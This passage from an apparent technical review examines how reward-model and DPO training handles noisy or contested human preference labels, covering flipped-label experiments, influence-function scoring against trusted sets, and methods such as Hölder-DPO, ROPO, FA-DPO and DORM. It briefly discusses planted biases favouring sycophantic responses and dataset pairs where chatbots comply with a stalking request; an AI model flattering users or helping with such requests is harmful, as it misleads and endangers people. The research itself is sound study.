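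Asking people to pick the best of the three answers distinguishes the two populations. In the first, each answer gets a third of the votes, while in the second the blunt and gentle answers get half each and the neutral one gets none. Ouaguenouni and colleagues prove that two established measures of disagreement need this three-way information. One is the variance of an answer's rank, which for the blunt answer is 2/3 in the first population and 1 in the second. The other is divisiveness, which compares an answer's standing among people who prefer it to some alternative with its standing among people who do not.

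In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about correlated tastes, where, for example, people who like one blunt answer tend to like another. If people's scores follow a normal distribution, infinitely many patterns of correlation fit the same pairwise choices, but asking people to choose the best of three answers determines the pattern.

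Pairwise comparisons are enough to work out how common each ranking of the blunt, neutral and gentle answers is under some assumptions, but the result depends on which assumption is used. If every pair splits 50–50, the Plackett–Luce model, the usual extension of Bradley–Terry to rankings, implies that all six rankings are equally common. The same splits imply two opposed camps if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the answers lie along a known line and people like an answer less the further it is from their favourite. A developer who adopts Plackett–Luce therefore rules out the two camps before collecting any labels.

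Three-way choices take more effort. By Ouaguenouni and colleagues' formula, estimating each answer's share of first places to within five percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, requires about 960 people making two comparisons each. Their analysis assumes that every person has one fixed ranking and reports it without error. If people instead picked one of the two opposed rankings at random each time, the best-of-three votes would look the same as if they were split into two firm camps, so developers would still need to ask the same people again to tell random choices from stable preferences.

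### Whether text and identities fill the gap

Real datasets include not only anonymous labels but also the prompts and responses, and sometimes the annotators' identities. A natural objection is that the theorem ignores this information, which would settle the matter.

A reward model can use the text to learn, for example, that people split 60–40 whenever they choose between a blunt answer and a gentle one. This improves the estimate of $\mu$ for such comparisons but does not show why people split. Saravanan and colleagues prove that $\tau$ and $\alpha$ can take any feasible values on each question, whatever their values on the others, so adding questions does not narrow the range. Text helps only if developers also assume which kinds of comparison produce which kinds of disagreement. They might assume that people who disagree about a sum have made a mistake, while people who disagree about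 tone have different tastes. The two answers to the fever question differ in both tone and dose, so either assumption could apply.

Knowing who gave each label is more useful, even if nobody answers the same question twice. If the people who choose the blunt answer to one prompt also choose it for the next, at least some of their disagreement persists. For two questions that both split 60–40, a covariance of $c$ between the same person's labels implies that $\tau$ is at least $c^2/0.96$ on each. A lack of correlation proves little, since someone can hold firm but unrelated views on two questions. The inference also requires shuffling the response order, because otherwise a habit of clicking the left-hand answer could look like a preference for blunt answers.

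In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that standard estimators cannot recover the variance of people's scores from anonymous labels, but that linking each label to one other label by the same person is enough. Their method trains a model to predict how one person will answer two different comparisons, then gives it the same comparison twice to predict the result of a repeat that nobody carried out. This works only if choices follow a known rule such as Bradley–Terry and predictions learned from different comparisons carry over to identical ones.

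Developers may know even more, such as each annotator's type. Suppose there are five equally common types. Four choose answer A 75 per cent of the time, and the fifth chooses B 99.9 per cent of the time. About 60 per cent of the pooled labels are then for A. Under Bradley–Terry, A's score is 1.1 higher than B's for each of the first four types, but B's is 6.9 higher for the fifth, so B has the higher average score across types.

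Shirali and colleagues recover this average with a loss that trains only on comparisons where one annotator of each type has voted and all the votes agree. In the example, unanimous votes for B are about 12 times as common as unanimous votes for A, so the model learns to prefer B. Discarding disagreement protects the minority here, because the fifth type almost always votes for B and so prevents a unanimous vote for A. But only about one panel in 240 is unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, no loss of this direct kind can use the other panels and still guarantee finding the best model. The method also treats consistent votes as a sign of strong feeling, although a person can always vote the same way on something that hardly matters to them.

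If the types are unknown, some methods try to infer them from the labels with expectation-maximization (EM), as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes. Shirali and colleagues warn that this requires additional assumptions. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes also using the time people take to answer. Developers must then decide when a quick answer means a clear preference and when it means haste.

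### Persistent dissent can be wrong

Suppose the developers repeat the fever question and offer an abstain button. The four annotators who chose the fluent answer choose it again, the fifth chooses the safe one again, and nobody abstains. If larger samples show the same pattern, $\mu$ is 0.6, $\tau$ is 0.64 and $\alpha$ is 0. The developers now know all three quantities, but the values would be the same if the fluent answer had the right dose and the fifth annotator had misread it. Because the same labels, repeats and abstentions could occur whichever answer is safe, the developers can't determine who is right from any test based on them alone.

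Applying the sorting rule to these numbers would lead to personalising, and the model would then give the dangerous dose to parents who like fluent answers. Saravanan and colleagues note that persistent disagreement can come from stable differences in how annotators interpret the task, as well as from differences in values.

An annotator's consistency does not show whether their labels are correct. A pharmacist may object to an overdose every time, but an annotator who learned the wrong dose limit will be just as consistent. A tired annotator may notice the overdose on only six readings out of ten, but those six objections are still correct. A filter that keeps only repeatable labels would keep the labels based on the wrong limit and discard some of the correct objections.

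Repeat labels from the same people therefore suit questions of taste. Questions of fact still need outside evidence, such as a dosing table or a test run of a program, but repeat labels can show where that evidence is worth getting. If two camps keep giving opposite answers to a dosing question, someone has to check the dosing table to learn which camp's labels to keep, because more votes from the same people will not settle it.

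## Experiments with deliberately flipped labels

With real data, developers rarely know whether a downweighted label was wrong. Researchers can get around this by adding errors themselves. They take comparisons with labels they assume are correct, reverse a chosen share at random, and train one model with a robust method and another without it. They then compare the two models' answers and check whether the method found the reversed labels. These experiments are the strongest evidence that downweighting works, because the researchers know which labels they changed.

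### Film reviews with up to 40 per cent of labels flipped

Fujisawa and colleagues first tested Hölder-DPO, their redescending loss, on IMDb film reviews. GPT2-large, a small language model from 2019, read the first 20 tokens of each review and wrote four continuations, which gave six pairs. SiEBERT, a model that rates sentiment, scored the continuations, and the higher-scoring one in each pair counted as better. The researchers dropped pairs whose scores differed by 0.1 or less, which left 12,000, and trained on 10,000 of these after flipping 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the labels.

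SiEBERT then scored what the trained models wrote for 2,000 other prompts. Averaged over ten runs, Hölder-DPO scored higher than plain DPO, conservative DPO, robust DPO and Dr. DPO at every flip rate. Its score fell only slightly as the share of flipped labels rose.

Finding the flipped labels proved harder than resisting them. Hölder-DPO estimated the contamination rate accurately up to 20 per cent, but its estimates were too low beyond that. For the 40 per cent condition, Fujisawa and colleagues give the estimated rate and the precision, which is the share of flagged labels that really were flipped. With 4,000 flipped labels among 10,000, their figures correspond to roughly these counts:

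| γ | Average score | Labels flagged | Flipped labels among them | Clean labels among them | Flipped labels missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 2,500 | 1,610 | 890 | 2,390 |
| 2 | 0.942 | 2,370 | 2,200 | 170 | 1,800 |
| 4 | 0.945 | 3,080 | 2,740 | 340 | 1,260 |
| 6 | 0.956 | 4,120 | 3,430 | 690 | 570 |
| 8 | 0.947 | 4,380 | 3,440 | 940 | 560 |

At the default setting of γ = 2, nearly all the flagged labels are wrong, but the method misses almost half of the flipped ones. Deleting the flagged labels would lower the error rate only from 40 to 24 per cent. At γ = 6, deletion would lower it to about 10 per cent but would also remove 690 correct labels, more than a tenth of all correct labels. Raising γ from 6 to 8 flags about 260 more labels, almost all of them correct. The best setting is therefore the one whose estimated error rate is closest to the true rate, which, as Fujisawa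 and colleagues acknowledge, developers usually don't know.

The row for γ = 1 fits the earlier calculation for a 60–40 split. With γ = 1, the loss trains the model to match the split in the labels, while with γ = 2 it pushes the model towards certainty in the majority's choice. Certainty is right here because most labels are correct for every kind of comparison. This may be why the score and the precision both rise so much between the first two rows.

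### Dialogue tests

For dialogue, Fujisawa and colleagues used Golden HH, an edited version of Anthropic HH. The original dataset, from the AI company Anthropic, contains people's choices between chatbot replies and is meant to make models helpful and harmless. In Golden HH, text by GPT-4 replaces low-quality responses and serves as the preferred answer. The researchers flipped up to 40 per cent of its 42,500 training labels and trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Phi-2. Hölder-DPO had the highest win rates with both models, and with Phi-2 it was the only method whose answers beat the GPT-4 text more than half the time.

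It also detected the flipped labels almost perfectly, but this is easy on Golden HH because the preferred answers come from a different source than the rejected ones. A model can therefore detect a flipped label from the answers' style, without assessing which answer is better. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, plain DPO trained on unflipped data identified the preferred answer in 98.9 per cent of test pairs on Golden HH, but only 68.2 per cent on UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated ratings.

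The third test used larger models and OASST1, a collection of conversations in 35 languages, again with 40 per cent of the training labels flipped. The table shows how often the judge chose the trained model's answer over the dataset's preferred one.

| Loss | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Robust DPO | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Hölder-DPO | 0.63 | 0.65 |

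Dr. DPO came closest to Hölder-DPO, and its influence weights have almost the same form. Fujisawa and colleagues call this measure the GPT-4 win rate, but in their list of models the judge is GPT-4.1 nano, a much smaller model.

### A quarter of Anthropic HH

Fujisawa and colleagues then applied Hölder-DPO to the original Anthropic HH data, with no labels flipped, and estimated that about 25 per cent of the labels were wrong. When they removed the flagged comparisons and retrained, win rates improved for every method they tried. Plain DPO on the filtered data beat Hölder-DPO on the full data.

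An older study, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), found the same fraction by a different method. The researchers trained ten reward models on Anthropic HH, shuffling the data differently for each. For about a quarter of the training labels, the models on average scored the rejected response higher, even though they had trained on those labels. As a check, the researchers had GPT-4 relabel a separate validation set. It agreed with 96 per cent of the human labels in the group where the reward models most strongly favoured the chosen response, but with only 16 per cent in the group where they most strongly favoured the rejected one.

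Some of these labels are plainly mistakes. One person asked how to study efficiently for a test, and "That's a tough one" was recorded as better than a paragraph of sensible advice.

However, ordinary disagreement could also produce a figure of 25 per cent. Wang and colleagues note that, according to OpenAI, Anthropic and others, crowdworkers agree with one another only 60 to 70 per cent of the time. If every comparison split in the same proportion and people chose independently, between 18 and 28 per cent of labels would be in the minority. A method that flagged every minority label, right or wrong, would therefore flag about as many as Hölder-DPO did.

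Fujisawa and colleagues inspected the removed comparisons and found many in which both responses complied with a request that a chatbot should refuse. In one, the user asked where to hide a camera or tracker among someone's belongings, and the annotator chose the vaguer answer. Fujisawa and colleagues count this label as flipped because, they argue, the more informative answer is better "from a helpfulness perspective".

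The annotator may have been judging harm instead. If neither answer refuses, the one that gives a stalker less help is arguably better, and the dataset's purpose includes harmlessness, so on that reading the label is correct. These labels are better described as contested than as errors, because the disagreement is about which standard applies, and calling them errors assumes one standard without arguing for it.

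Removing such pairs may still be justified, because either label trains the model to prefer one compliant answer to another when a refusal would be better than both. But removal also discards the evidence that someone wanted the model to reveal less. Replacing the pair with a refusal and a compliant answer, then collecting a new label, would keep that evidence.

The improved win rates show that the judge preferred the new models' answers, which matters to developers who share its standards, but they cannot show which reading is right. If the judge also favours informative answers, removing labels that favour less informative ones could raise the win rate whether or not those labels were valid. An average over all prompts could also hide a change in how the model handles dangerous requests. The developers could check by counting refusals before and after filtering, and by showing the removed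 pairs to new annotators with explicit instructions about whether to prioritise helpfulness or avoiding harm.

### Robust DPO and ROPO in 2024

The first flipped-label experiments on DPO are now mainly of historical interest because their models are long outdated. Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO on IMDb and Anthropic HH. When they flipped many labels, DPO's performance dropped significantly, and robust DPO held up better than both DPO and conservative DPO.

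Later researchers, who used robust DPO as a baseline for their own methods, found smaller and less reliable benefits. Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, with 40 per cent of the labels flipped. Robust DPO's summaries beat the dataset's preferred summaries in 52.6 per cent of comparisons, and DPO's did so in 49.6 per cent. On the OASST1 data used in the Hölder-DPO paper, robust DPO did slightly worse than DPO. Researchers may tune a rival's method less carefully than their own, so these comparisons probably understate what robust DPO can do.

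Liang and colleagues set the filter in their method, ROPO, to drop the 20 per cent of comparisons with the highest losses. They tested ROPO on three datasets with 0, 20 and 40 per cent of labels flipped, using GPT-4 as the judge. On TL;DR with Mistral-7B, DPO's win rate fell from 63.0 per cent with no labels flipped to 49.6 per cent with 40 per cent flipped, while ROPO's fell only from 79.0 to 75.8 per cent. The gap was smaller on UltraFeedback, where DPO's win rate was 82.7 per cent and ROPO's was 87.7 per cent with 40 per cent flipped.

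ROPO's filter was much less precise than Hölder-DPO's. In a test on TL;DR with Llama-2-7B, 60 per cent of the comparisons with the highest ROPO losses had flipped labels, so two in five of the comparisons it would remove had not been flipped. Ranking by the DPO loss was worse, with flipped labels in only about 34 per cent of the highest-loss comparisons.

Liang and colleagues recognised that the filter might discard an important prompt, such as one meant to reduce occupational discrimination, because its label is wrong. ROPO therefore has the model write new responses to the discarded prompts and adds back a comparison in which one of the original responses beats a new one. This restores the prompt but not the annotator's choice between the two original responses.

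Liang and colleagues also note that DPO's softer probabilities "could potentially avoid discrimination against minorities", and they keep a small component of the DPO loss in ROPO for this reason. The larger, robust component reaches its optimum when the model is completely certain of whichever answer more than half of people prefer. Summarisation did better with a stronger robust component and dialogue with a weaker one, which they attribute to summarisation being more objective.

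ROPO also beat DPO on unflipped labels, which Liang and colleagues take as a sign that the original datasets contain many errors. But their breakdown of the method suggests that, at least for UltraFeedback with Mistral-7B, the improvement came from extra data rather than from downweighting. In that setting, DPO scored 90.6 per cent on the unflipped labels. ROPO's robust component scored 89.2 alone and 89.4 with the filter. ROPO overtook DPO, with 91.1, only when it also added the new responses.

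### Two reward models that filter for each other

A model that filters its own training data can reinforce its own mistakes. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, try to prevent this with collaborative reward modelling, which trains two reward models side by side. From each batch of comparisons, each model selects those with recorded choices to which it assigns the highest probability, and the other model trains on that selection. The researchers also order the comparisons from easy to difficult, so that neither model gets far ahead of the other.

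They trained models with three billion parameters on several datasets and measured how often each model scored the preferred response higher. Averaged over the test sets, the results were:

| Labels flipped | Standard reward model | Collaborative reward modelling |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.4 | 76.9 |
| 20% | 67.8 | 74.2 |
| 40% | 63.4 | 68.2 |

The gains were largest for models trained on Anthropic HH and tested on RewardBench, a separate benchmark. Their accuracy rose from 66.5 to 77.6 per cent with no labels flipped, and from 64.4 to 74.4 per cent with 40 per cent flipped. On held-out comparisons from Anthropic HH, accuracy with 40 per cent flipped rose only from 60.0 to 61.1 per cent. Reward models trained with the robust DPO and ROPO losses averaged 62.3 and 57.7 per cent respectively at this flip rate, both below the standard model. The poor result for ROPO contrasts sharply with Liang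 and colleagues' own findings, although the models trained here were reward models rather than language models.

Using a second model helped. Accuracy was clearly lower when Zhang and colleagues let each model filter for itself. The two models can correct each other's chance errors because random flips affect them differently during training. But both learn from the same annotators, so if most annotators believe the same wrong dose is safe, both models will probably learn this and fail to correct each other. The method also needs an estimate of the noise rate, because by default each model discards that fraction of every batch.

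### Results from 2026

In October 2026, Luo and colleagues published a method that can reverse a label completely. As the share of flipped labels rose from 10 to 30 per cent, the method's win rate did not fall and stayed above that of DPO trained on unflipped labels.

A method that handles planted flips well may not improve results on ordinary data. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) compared several methods with plain DPO on UltraFeedback without flipping any labels. For Qwen2.5-7B on the dataset's own test prompts, robust DPO won 47.3 per cent of its comparisons with plain DPO and Dr. DPO won 48.7 per cent, so both did slightly worse than plain DPO. ROPO won 58.6 per cent and PLC-DPO won 58.8 per cent.

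PLC-DPO distinguishes between flipped labels and ties. For each comparison, it mixes three losses according to how strongly the model agrees with the label: one follows the label, one reverses it, and one pulls the model towards indifference. Cho and colleagues count a comparison as a tie if the responses are equally good, equally bad, or too close for the model to tell apart. Treating a minority's labels as ties is gentler than reversing them, but it can still misrepresent the minority. If people hold firm views and split 60–40, a model that learns indifference is wrong about both groups.

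### Flips that depend on the comparison

In all the experiments with deliberately flipped labels so far, every label had the same chance of being flipped. Xu and colleagues designed FA-DPO for flip rates that differ between comparisons. It trains a second, much simpler model to estimate the probability that each label was flipped, and uses the estimates to correct the DPO loss. When the estimate exceeds one half, the correction reverses the label.

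The test of FA-DPO used 42,400 of the 61,100 UltraFeedback pairs, leaving out those whose two responses had similar ratings. A randomly generated rule computed each pair's flip probability from features such as response length, and flipped the label if that probability was above 0.8. The rule was tuned to flip between 10 and 40 per cent of the data. FA-DPO's own noise model was given only the response lengths, so that it would not match the rule perfectly.

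With 40 per cent of the labels flipped, Pythia-1B trained with plain DPO picked the better response in 51.9 per cent of clean test pairs, barely above chance. Robust DPO and ROPO, which were built for uniform noise, gave little protection against these patterned errors, scoring 47.7 and 54.1 per cent. FA-DPO scored 70.8 per cent. With Llama-3.1-8B, FA-DPO scored 78.9 per cent and DPO 65.0, and their win rates were 68.5 and 56.1 per cent.

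Win rates in this experiment were erratic. For Pythia-1B, DPO's win rate fell from 67.0 per cent without flips to 56.4 per cent when 20 per cent of labels were flipped, then rose to about 64 per cent when 40 per cent were flipped, even though its accuracy fell throughout. Differences of a few points in win rate therefore mean little here.

FA-DPO's large advantage in accuracy also depends on how Xu and colleagues created the noise. The rule they used to flip labels has the same mathematical form as the method's noise model, and length is an important input to both. The method could recover the pattern because its noise model already assumed roughly the right kind of pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) also reports that a method without an explicit noise model is more accurate than existing robust methods under both random and length-dependent flips.

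However, a pattern in the labels may reflect sincere preferences rather than errors. Xu and colleagues assume that everyone shares one underlying set of preferences and that distraction or tampering corrupts the labels. If some annotators instead sincerely prefer the less detailed of two long answers, their choices would depend predictably on length, and FA-DPO could learn to treat those choices as flips and reverse them.

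Zhu and colleagues tested another kind of dependence, in which flips are more common when two responses have similar scores. This is realistic for careless mistakes, but sincere disagreement is also most common on close comparisons. An experimenter who adds errors there assumes that contrary labels on close comparisons are noise.

### Planted flips contain no valid dissent

A planted flip is wrong by definition and does not reflect the judgment of any annotator or group. A method can discard every planted flip without discarding anyone's view, so success in these experiments does not show how it treats a correct minority. The closest thing to lost dissent is the clean labels that Hölder-DPO flagged by mistake, but these belong to no particular group or viewpoint, and many similar labels remain in the data.

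Random flips also leave most labels correct in every large topic. If an experimenter flips 40 per cent of labels regardless of content, about 60 per cent of the labels on medicine doses, for example, stay correct. Random flips therefore almost never produce a shared misconception or a cluster of errors in a specialist topic, the two cases where downweighting does the most damage.

The experiments also remove much of the ordinary disagreement before they begin. Fujisawa and colleagues dropped close pairs from the film reviews, and Xu and colleagues removed nearly a third of UltraFeedback. Luo and colleagues prove that flips are much easier to find when people mostly agree. Suppose a label is as likely to be flipped as not, and a test for flips is given the exact split in people's true preferences. With one label per comparison, even the best test errs as often as people sincerely choose the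 less popular answer, which is 2 per cent of the time on a 98–2 question and 40 per cent on a 60–40 question. To find every flip among 10,000 comparisons, only about one person in 10,000 could sincerely prefer the less popular answer in each comparison.

Planted flips can produce the same 60–40 split as sincere disagreement, and the two cannot be told apart from the labels alone. A method that assigns full confidence to the majority's answer passes a test with planted flips, even though it would discard the minority's view if the disagreement were sincere.

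Finally, some of the original labels may be wrong. Suppose a quarter of 10,000 human labels are mistakes, and the researchers flip 4,000 at random. About 1,000 of those flips turn a mistake into a correct label, but the researchers still count them as errors. In the medicine example, if the dataset records the majority's choice of the dangerous answer, flipping it produces the fifth annotator's label, and a method that discards that label is credited with catching an error.

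Researchers could adapt the design to test whether downweighting discards valid dissent. They could take 300 dosage comparisons that a pharmacist has checked, flip the labels on 200 of them to favor the more fluent answer, and leave the rest of the dataset alone. They could then measure how many of the 100 remaining correct labels keep their weight, and which doses the trained model recommends.

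## Flagging labels by their effect on a trusted validation set

Developers who have a small set of comparisons they trust, such as ones a pharmacist has checked, can use it to judge the rest of their data. They again use the influence function, but now to estimate how giving each training label more weight would change the reward model's loss on the trusted set, instead of how it would change the fitted parameters. A label that would raise this loss can count as harmful even if most annotators agree with it.

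### How one label changes the validation loss

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, give each training label $d$ the score

$$I(d) = -\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla \ell(d),$$

where $\ell(d)$ is the loss on that label, $L_{\text{val}}$ is the loss on the trusted set, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss.

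The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The training gradient $\nabla \ell(d)$ gives the direction in which the label pulls the parameters and how strongly. The inverse Hessian converts this pull into a shift in the fitted parameters, which is small in directions where the training loss curves steeply and large where it is nearly flat. The validation gradient converts the shift into a change in the loss on the trusted set. A positive score means extra weight on the label would raise this loss, so the label looks harmful.

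For the four-to-one vote on the fever question, a fitted model whose only parameter is the gap between the two scores gives answer A a probability of 0.8. If the trusted set is a single comparison in which a pharmacist prefers B, the fifth annotator's label scores −4 and each of the other four scores +1. If the trusted label is for A instead, with the same training data and model, the fifth annotator's label scores +1 and each of the others scores −0.25.

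More generally, suppose that a share $p$ of the training labels and a share $t$ of the trusted labels are for A. A label for B scores $(t-p)/(1-p)$, so it looks harmful if B has less support in the trusted set than in the training data, and helpful if B has more. If the two shares are equal, every score is zero. A trusted set with the same 60–40 split as the training data would therefore leave the minority's labels alone, unlike the default Hölder-DPO loss.

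When the model's training loss is at its minimum, the gradients from all the training labels cancel, so the labels' scores add up to zero. Unless every score is zero, some labels will look harmful even if all of them are correct. A positive score is therefore weak evidence of a mistake, and developers need another way to decide how many labels to act on.

### Avoiding the inverse Hessian

Min and colleagues' reward model is Llama-3-8B with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and keeps the rest fixed. That set still has 42 million parameters, so the Hessian would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries.

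They use an approximation called DataInf, which treats the Hessian as an average of simple matrices, one for each training label. Each of these has an exact inverse that is easy to write down. DataInf averages the inverses instead of inverting the average:

$$H^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{d}\left(I - \frac{v_d v_d^{\top}}{\lambda + v_d^{\top} v_d}\right),$$

where $v_d$ is the gradient of label $d$, $n$ is the number of labels, $I$ here is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverses finite. Computing a score now takes only dot products between gradients. The two orders of averaging and inverting give different results, and Min and colleagues acknowledge that the error may grow with the size of the model and that they cannot measure it directly at this scale.

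They also compress each gradient by shuffling its entries, multiplying each by +1 or −1 at random, and summing them into 65,536 bins, which roughly preserves the dot products. For 100,000 labels, this reduces storage from 15.6 terabytes to 24.4 gigabytes. Compression takes 11 hours, but computing the scores then takes only 92 seconds, so developers can quickly rescore the same labels with a different trusted set.

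Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, found that they could not identify bad labels without the Hessian. When they left it out and ranked labels only by how well their gradients matched the validation gradient, which takes even less compute, removing the worst-ranked labels worked about as well as removing labels at random.

### Planted length and flattery bias

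Min and colleagues took 15,000 labels from the helpfulness part of Anthropic HH. In a random fifth of them, they marked the longer response as preferred, which changed 6.56 per cent of all labels. In a separate experiment, they changed 4.17 per cent of labels to favour the more sycophantic response, the one that flatters the user or agrees too readily. Two language models rated how sycophantic each response was.

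Their trusted set for length, which they call the Concise set, was 2,629 held-out comparisons in which the original annotator had preferred the shorter response. Their set for flattery was 171 comparisons in which the annotator had preferred the less sycophantic response. Both sets contain ordinary annotators' labels, selected for the pattern they show, and no expert checked them.

The researchers measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen flipped label has a higher harm score than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Guessing gives 0.5. The influence scores reached 0.80 for length and 0.71 for flattery. Ranking labels by how improbable they were under the reward model, the signal a redescending loss uses, gave only 0.62 and 0.59, so the trusted set added information missing from the model's own predictions.

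An AUC of 0.80 means many false alarms when flipped labels are rare. At the threshold that catches 80 per cent of the length flips, Min and colleagues' detector also flags about a third of the unflipped labels. Of the roughly 5,500 labels it flags, about 790, or one in seven, were flipped. For flattery, the proportion is about one in 16. Some of the unflipped labels may have been wrong from the start, so these proportions may understate the detector's accuracy.

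### The cost of deleting 100 flagged labels

To test the method on real mistakes, Min and colleagues went back to the unaltered labels and took the 100 with the highest harm scores. Four people, including two of the paper's authors, chose the more helpful and honest response in each pair without seeing the original label. They did the same for 100 random labels.

| Labels judged | Mislabelled | Correct | Tie |
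|---|---|---|---|
| 100 flagged for length | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random, same data | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| 100 flagged for flattery | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| 100 random, same data | 33 | 59 | 8 |

Some of the flagged labels are plain mistakes. In one case, a person asked whom to call when locked out of a car, and the annotator preferred an answer about an app for jump-starting the engine to one that suggested roadside assistance.

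Automatically deleting the 100 labels flagged for length would remove 47 wrong labels, 38 correct ones and 15 on which either choice was reasonable. If 13 per cent of the 15,000 labels are wrong, as estimated from the random sample, the error rate would fall only to about 12.8 per cent. Reversing the 100 labels instead would correct 47 and make 38 wrong, a net gain of nine correct labels.

The loss of the 38 correct labels is also unlikely to be random. The Concise set contains only preferences for shorter responses, so the labels that conflict with it most will tend to be preferences for longer ones. These could easily include the label of an annotator who chose a longer answer because it warned about overdoses.

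The method is far more useful when a person reads the flagged labels before acting on them. An hour spent reading flagged labels would uncover three to four times as many length-related errors as an hour spent reading random ones. The reader's judgment still limits which errors are caught, since four people without a dosing table might approve the same dangerous answer that the original annotators did.

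Fein and Aranguiz-Dias tried deleting labels automatically on short summaries from TL;DR, using 100 trusted comparisons. Removing the 10 per cent of labels with the worst scores improved the reward model's accuracy by at most 1.5 per cent, which was not statistically significant. They used a small model and about 8,500 examples, so a larger experiment might find a clearer benefit.

### Replacing the trusted set

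Min and colleagues then repeated the search for length bias with the Verbose set, the remaining 3,492 held-out comparisons, in which annotators had preferred the longer response. The AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.20, meaning that a flipped label looked less harmful than an unflipped one four times out of five. Both trusted sets consisted of real people's preferences from the same dataset. Combining the two sets still allowed the bias to be detected, but less well than using the Concise set alone.

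As few as 50 trusted comparisons were enough to detect length bias, because every one of them favoured the shorter response. A random sample of 50 would represent a divided population much less reliably. If 60 per cent of people prefer answer A, its share of 50 random labels will often be anywhere from 50 to 70 per cent, and the method would mark whichever side was under-represented in the sample as harmful.

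The trusted set also has to resemble the training data. Min and colleagues replaced the Concise set with 145 comparisons from HelpSteer2 in which the shorter response was more helpful. The AUC fell to 0.620, just above the 0.616 from ranking labels by the model's own predictions. The set's size probably didn't cause the drop, since 50 comparisons from the right source had been enough. The prompts in HelpSteer2 are more varied, and a newer model wrote the responses.

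Reversing labels based on their scores had equally one-sided effects. In the data with planted length bias, Min and colleagues reversed the highest-scoring labels, 1.5 times as many as they had flipped, and retrained the reward model. The table shows the retrained model's agreement with annotators on each set. The pooled figures weight each set by its size.

| Training labels | Concise | Verbose | Pooled |
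|---|---|---|---|
| With planted bias | 49.9% | 44.9% | 47.1% |
| After reversing flagged labels | 64.1% | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| Original, unaltered | 58.5% | 41.8% | 49.0% |

Compared with the original labels, the procedure improved agreement where annotators preferred the shorter response, but reduced it by about as many comparisons where they preferred the longer one. All three models do slightly worse than chance overall, so it is unclear how a better reward model would respond. The flattery experiment was more encouraging, with pooled agreement rising from 68 per cent with the original labels to 70 per cent after the reversals. However, both experiments measured improvement on the same comparisons used to select which labels to reverse.

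In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) divided 5,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback into thirds by their estimated benefit to a validation set. Training on the middle third worked best. Training on the top third at first lowered the loss on separate test data and then raised it, a sign of overfitting. They attribute this to annotators' subjectivity, which makes a validation set an imperfect guide to what people want. But UltraFeedback's ratings come from a language model, so this experiment cannot show that human subjectivity was the cause. They also found that a comparison can help one model and harm another, which is a reason not to treat a harm score as a fixed property of the label.

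### Alice and Bob

Min and colleagues suggest using influence scores to teach annotators as well as to filter them. They simulate an expert, Alice, who has time to label only 432 comparisons, and a non-expert, Bob, who labels 8,218. Both see the same HelpSteer2 ratings of each response for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and differ only in how they weight them. Alice's weights are 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33, while one version of Bob has 1.1, 1, 3.1 and 3. If two answers are equally correct and coherent, but one is a point more complex and two points more verbose, Alice prefers the less verbose answer and Bob prefers the other.

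The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a reward model on Bob's labels.
2. Score each of Bob's labels by its effect on the loss on Alice's comparisons.
3. Treat the half with the higher scores as probable mistakes.
4. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two halves by their ratings, and give Bob the classifier's weights.

Bob's agreement with Alice started at about 73 per cent and rose by 15.8 per cent, averaged over five versions of Bob. The reward model's accuracy on Alice's comparisons rose by 2.2 per cent. Two baselines that compared the model's internal activations on the two sets of comparisons made the results worse.

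Suppose that Bob is right, perhaps because the users are engineers who need complex, detailed answers rather than the brief ones Alice prefers. The procedure would still move Bob's weights towards Alice's, and the researchers would record the same improvement, because they define accuracy as agreement with Alice. They assume that she is the expert, and they take her weights from earlier work that tuned them for RewardBench.

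Alice and Bob agree on every rating, so they have no factual dispute. Bob's labels express different but consistent priorities, which makes them valid dissent on a matter of value, but the procedure treats them as errors to correct. That is reasonable if Bob's job is to apply Alice's standard, but not if the developers hired him to represent people like himself.

### DORM and weights learned during training

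Influence scores describe small changes to a model that has already finished training. Other methods adjust the weights while the model trains. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DORM*, start with a weight of

$$w^0 = \exp(u - \gamma q),$$

where $u$ measures how much the reward model's prediction varies when parts of the network are switched off at random, $q$ measures how far the prediction is from the label, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. A label that contradicts a confident model thus starts with little weight, much as under a redescending loss.

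DORM then uses bilevel optimisation. An inner problem fits the model to the weighted training data, and an outer problem changes the weights to lower the loss on a validation set, with a penalty for moving them far from $w^0$. DORM keeps a second copy of the model to estimate how the weights affect the validation loss, which avoids computing the Hessian.

A model with 12 billion parameters scored 90.5 per cent on RewardBench with 50,000 training examples and 5,000 validation examples. ArmoRM, a smaller reward model trained on about 585,000 examples, scored 90.4, but another small model in the same comparison scored 89.9 with only 20,000. In a test with 3,500 validation examples, ordinary training scored 85.3 per cent. The starting weights alone raised this to 86.4, bilevel optimisation alone to 89.1, and both together to 90.2, so most of the gain came from the validation set. Language models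 trained with DORM's preferences beat those trained with an ordinary reward model's preferences 61.2 per cent of the time, according to a separate reward model.

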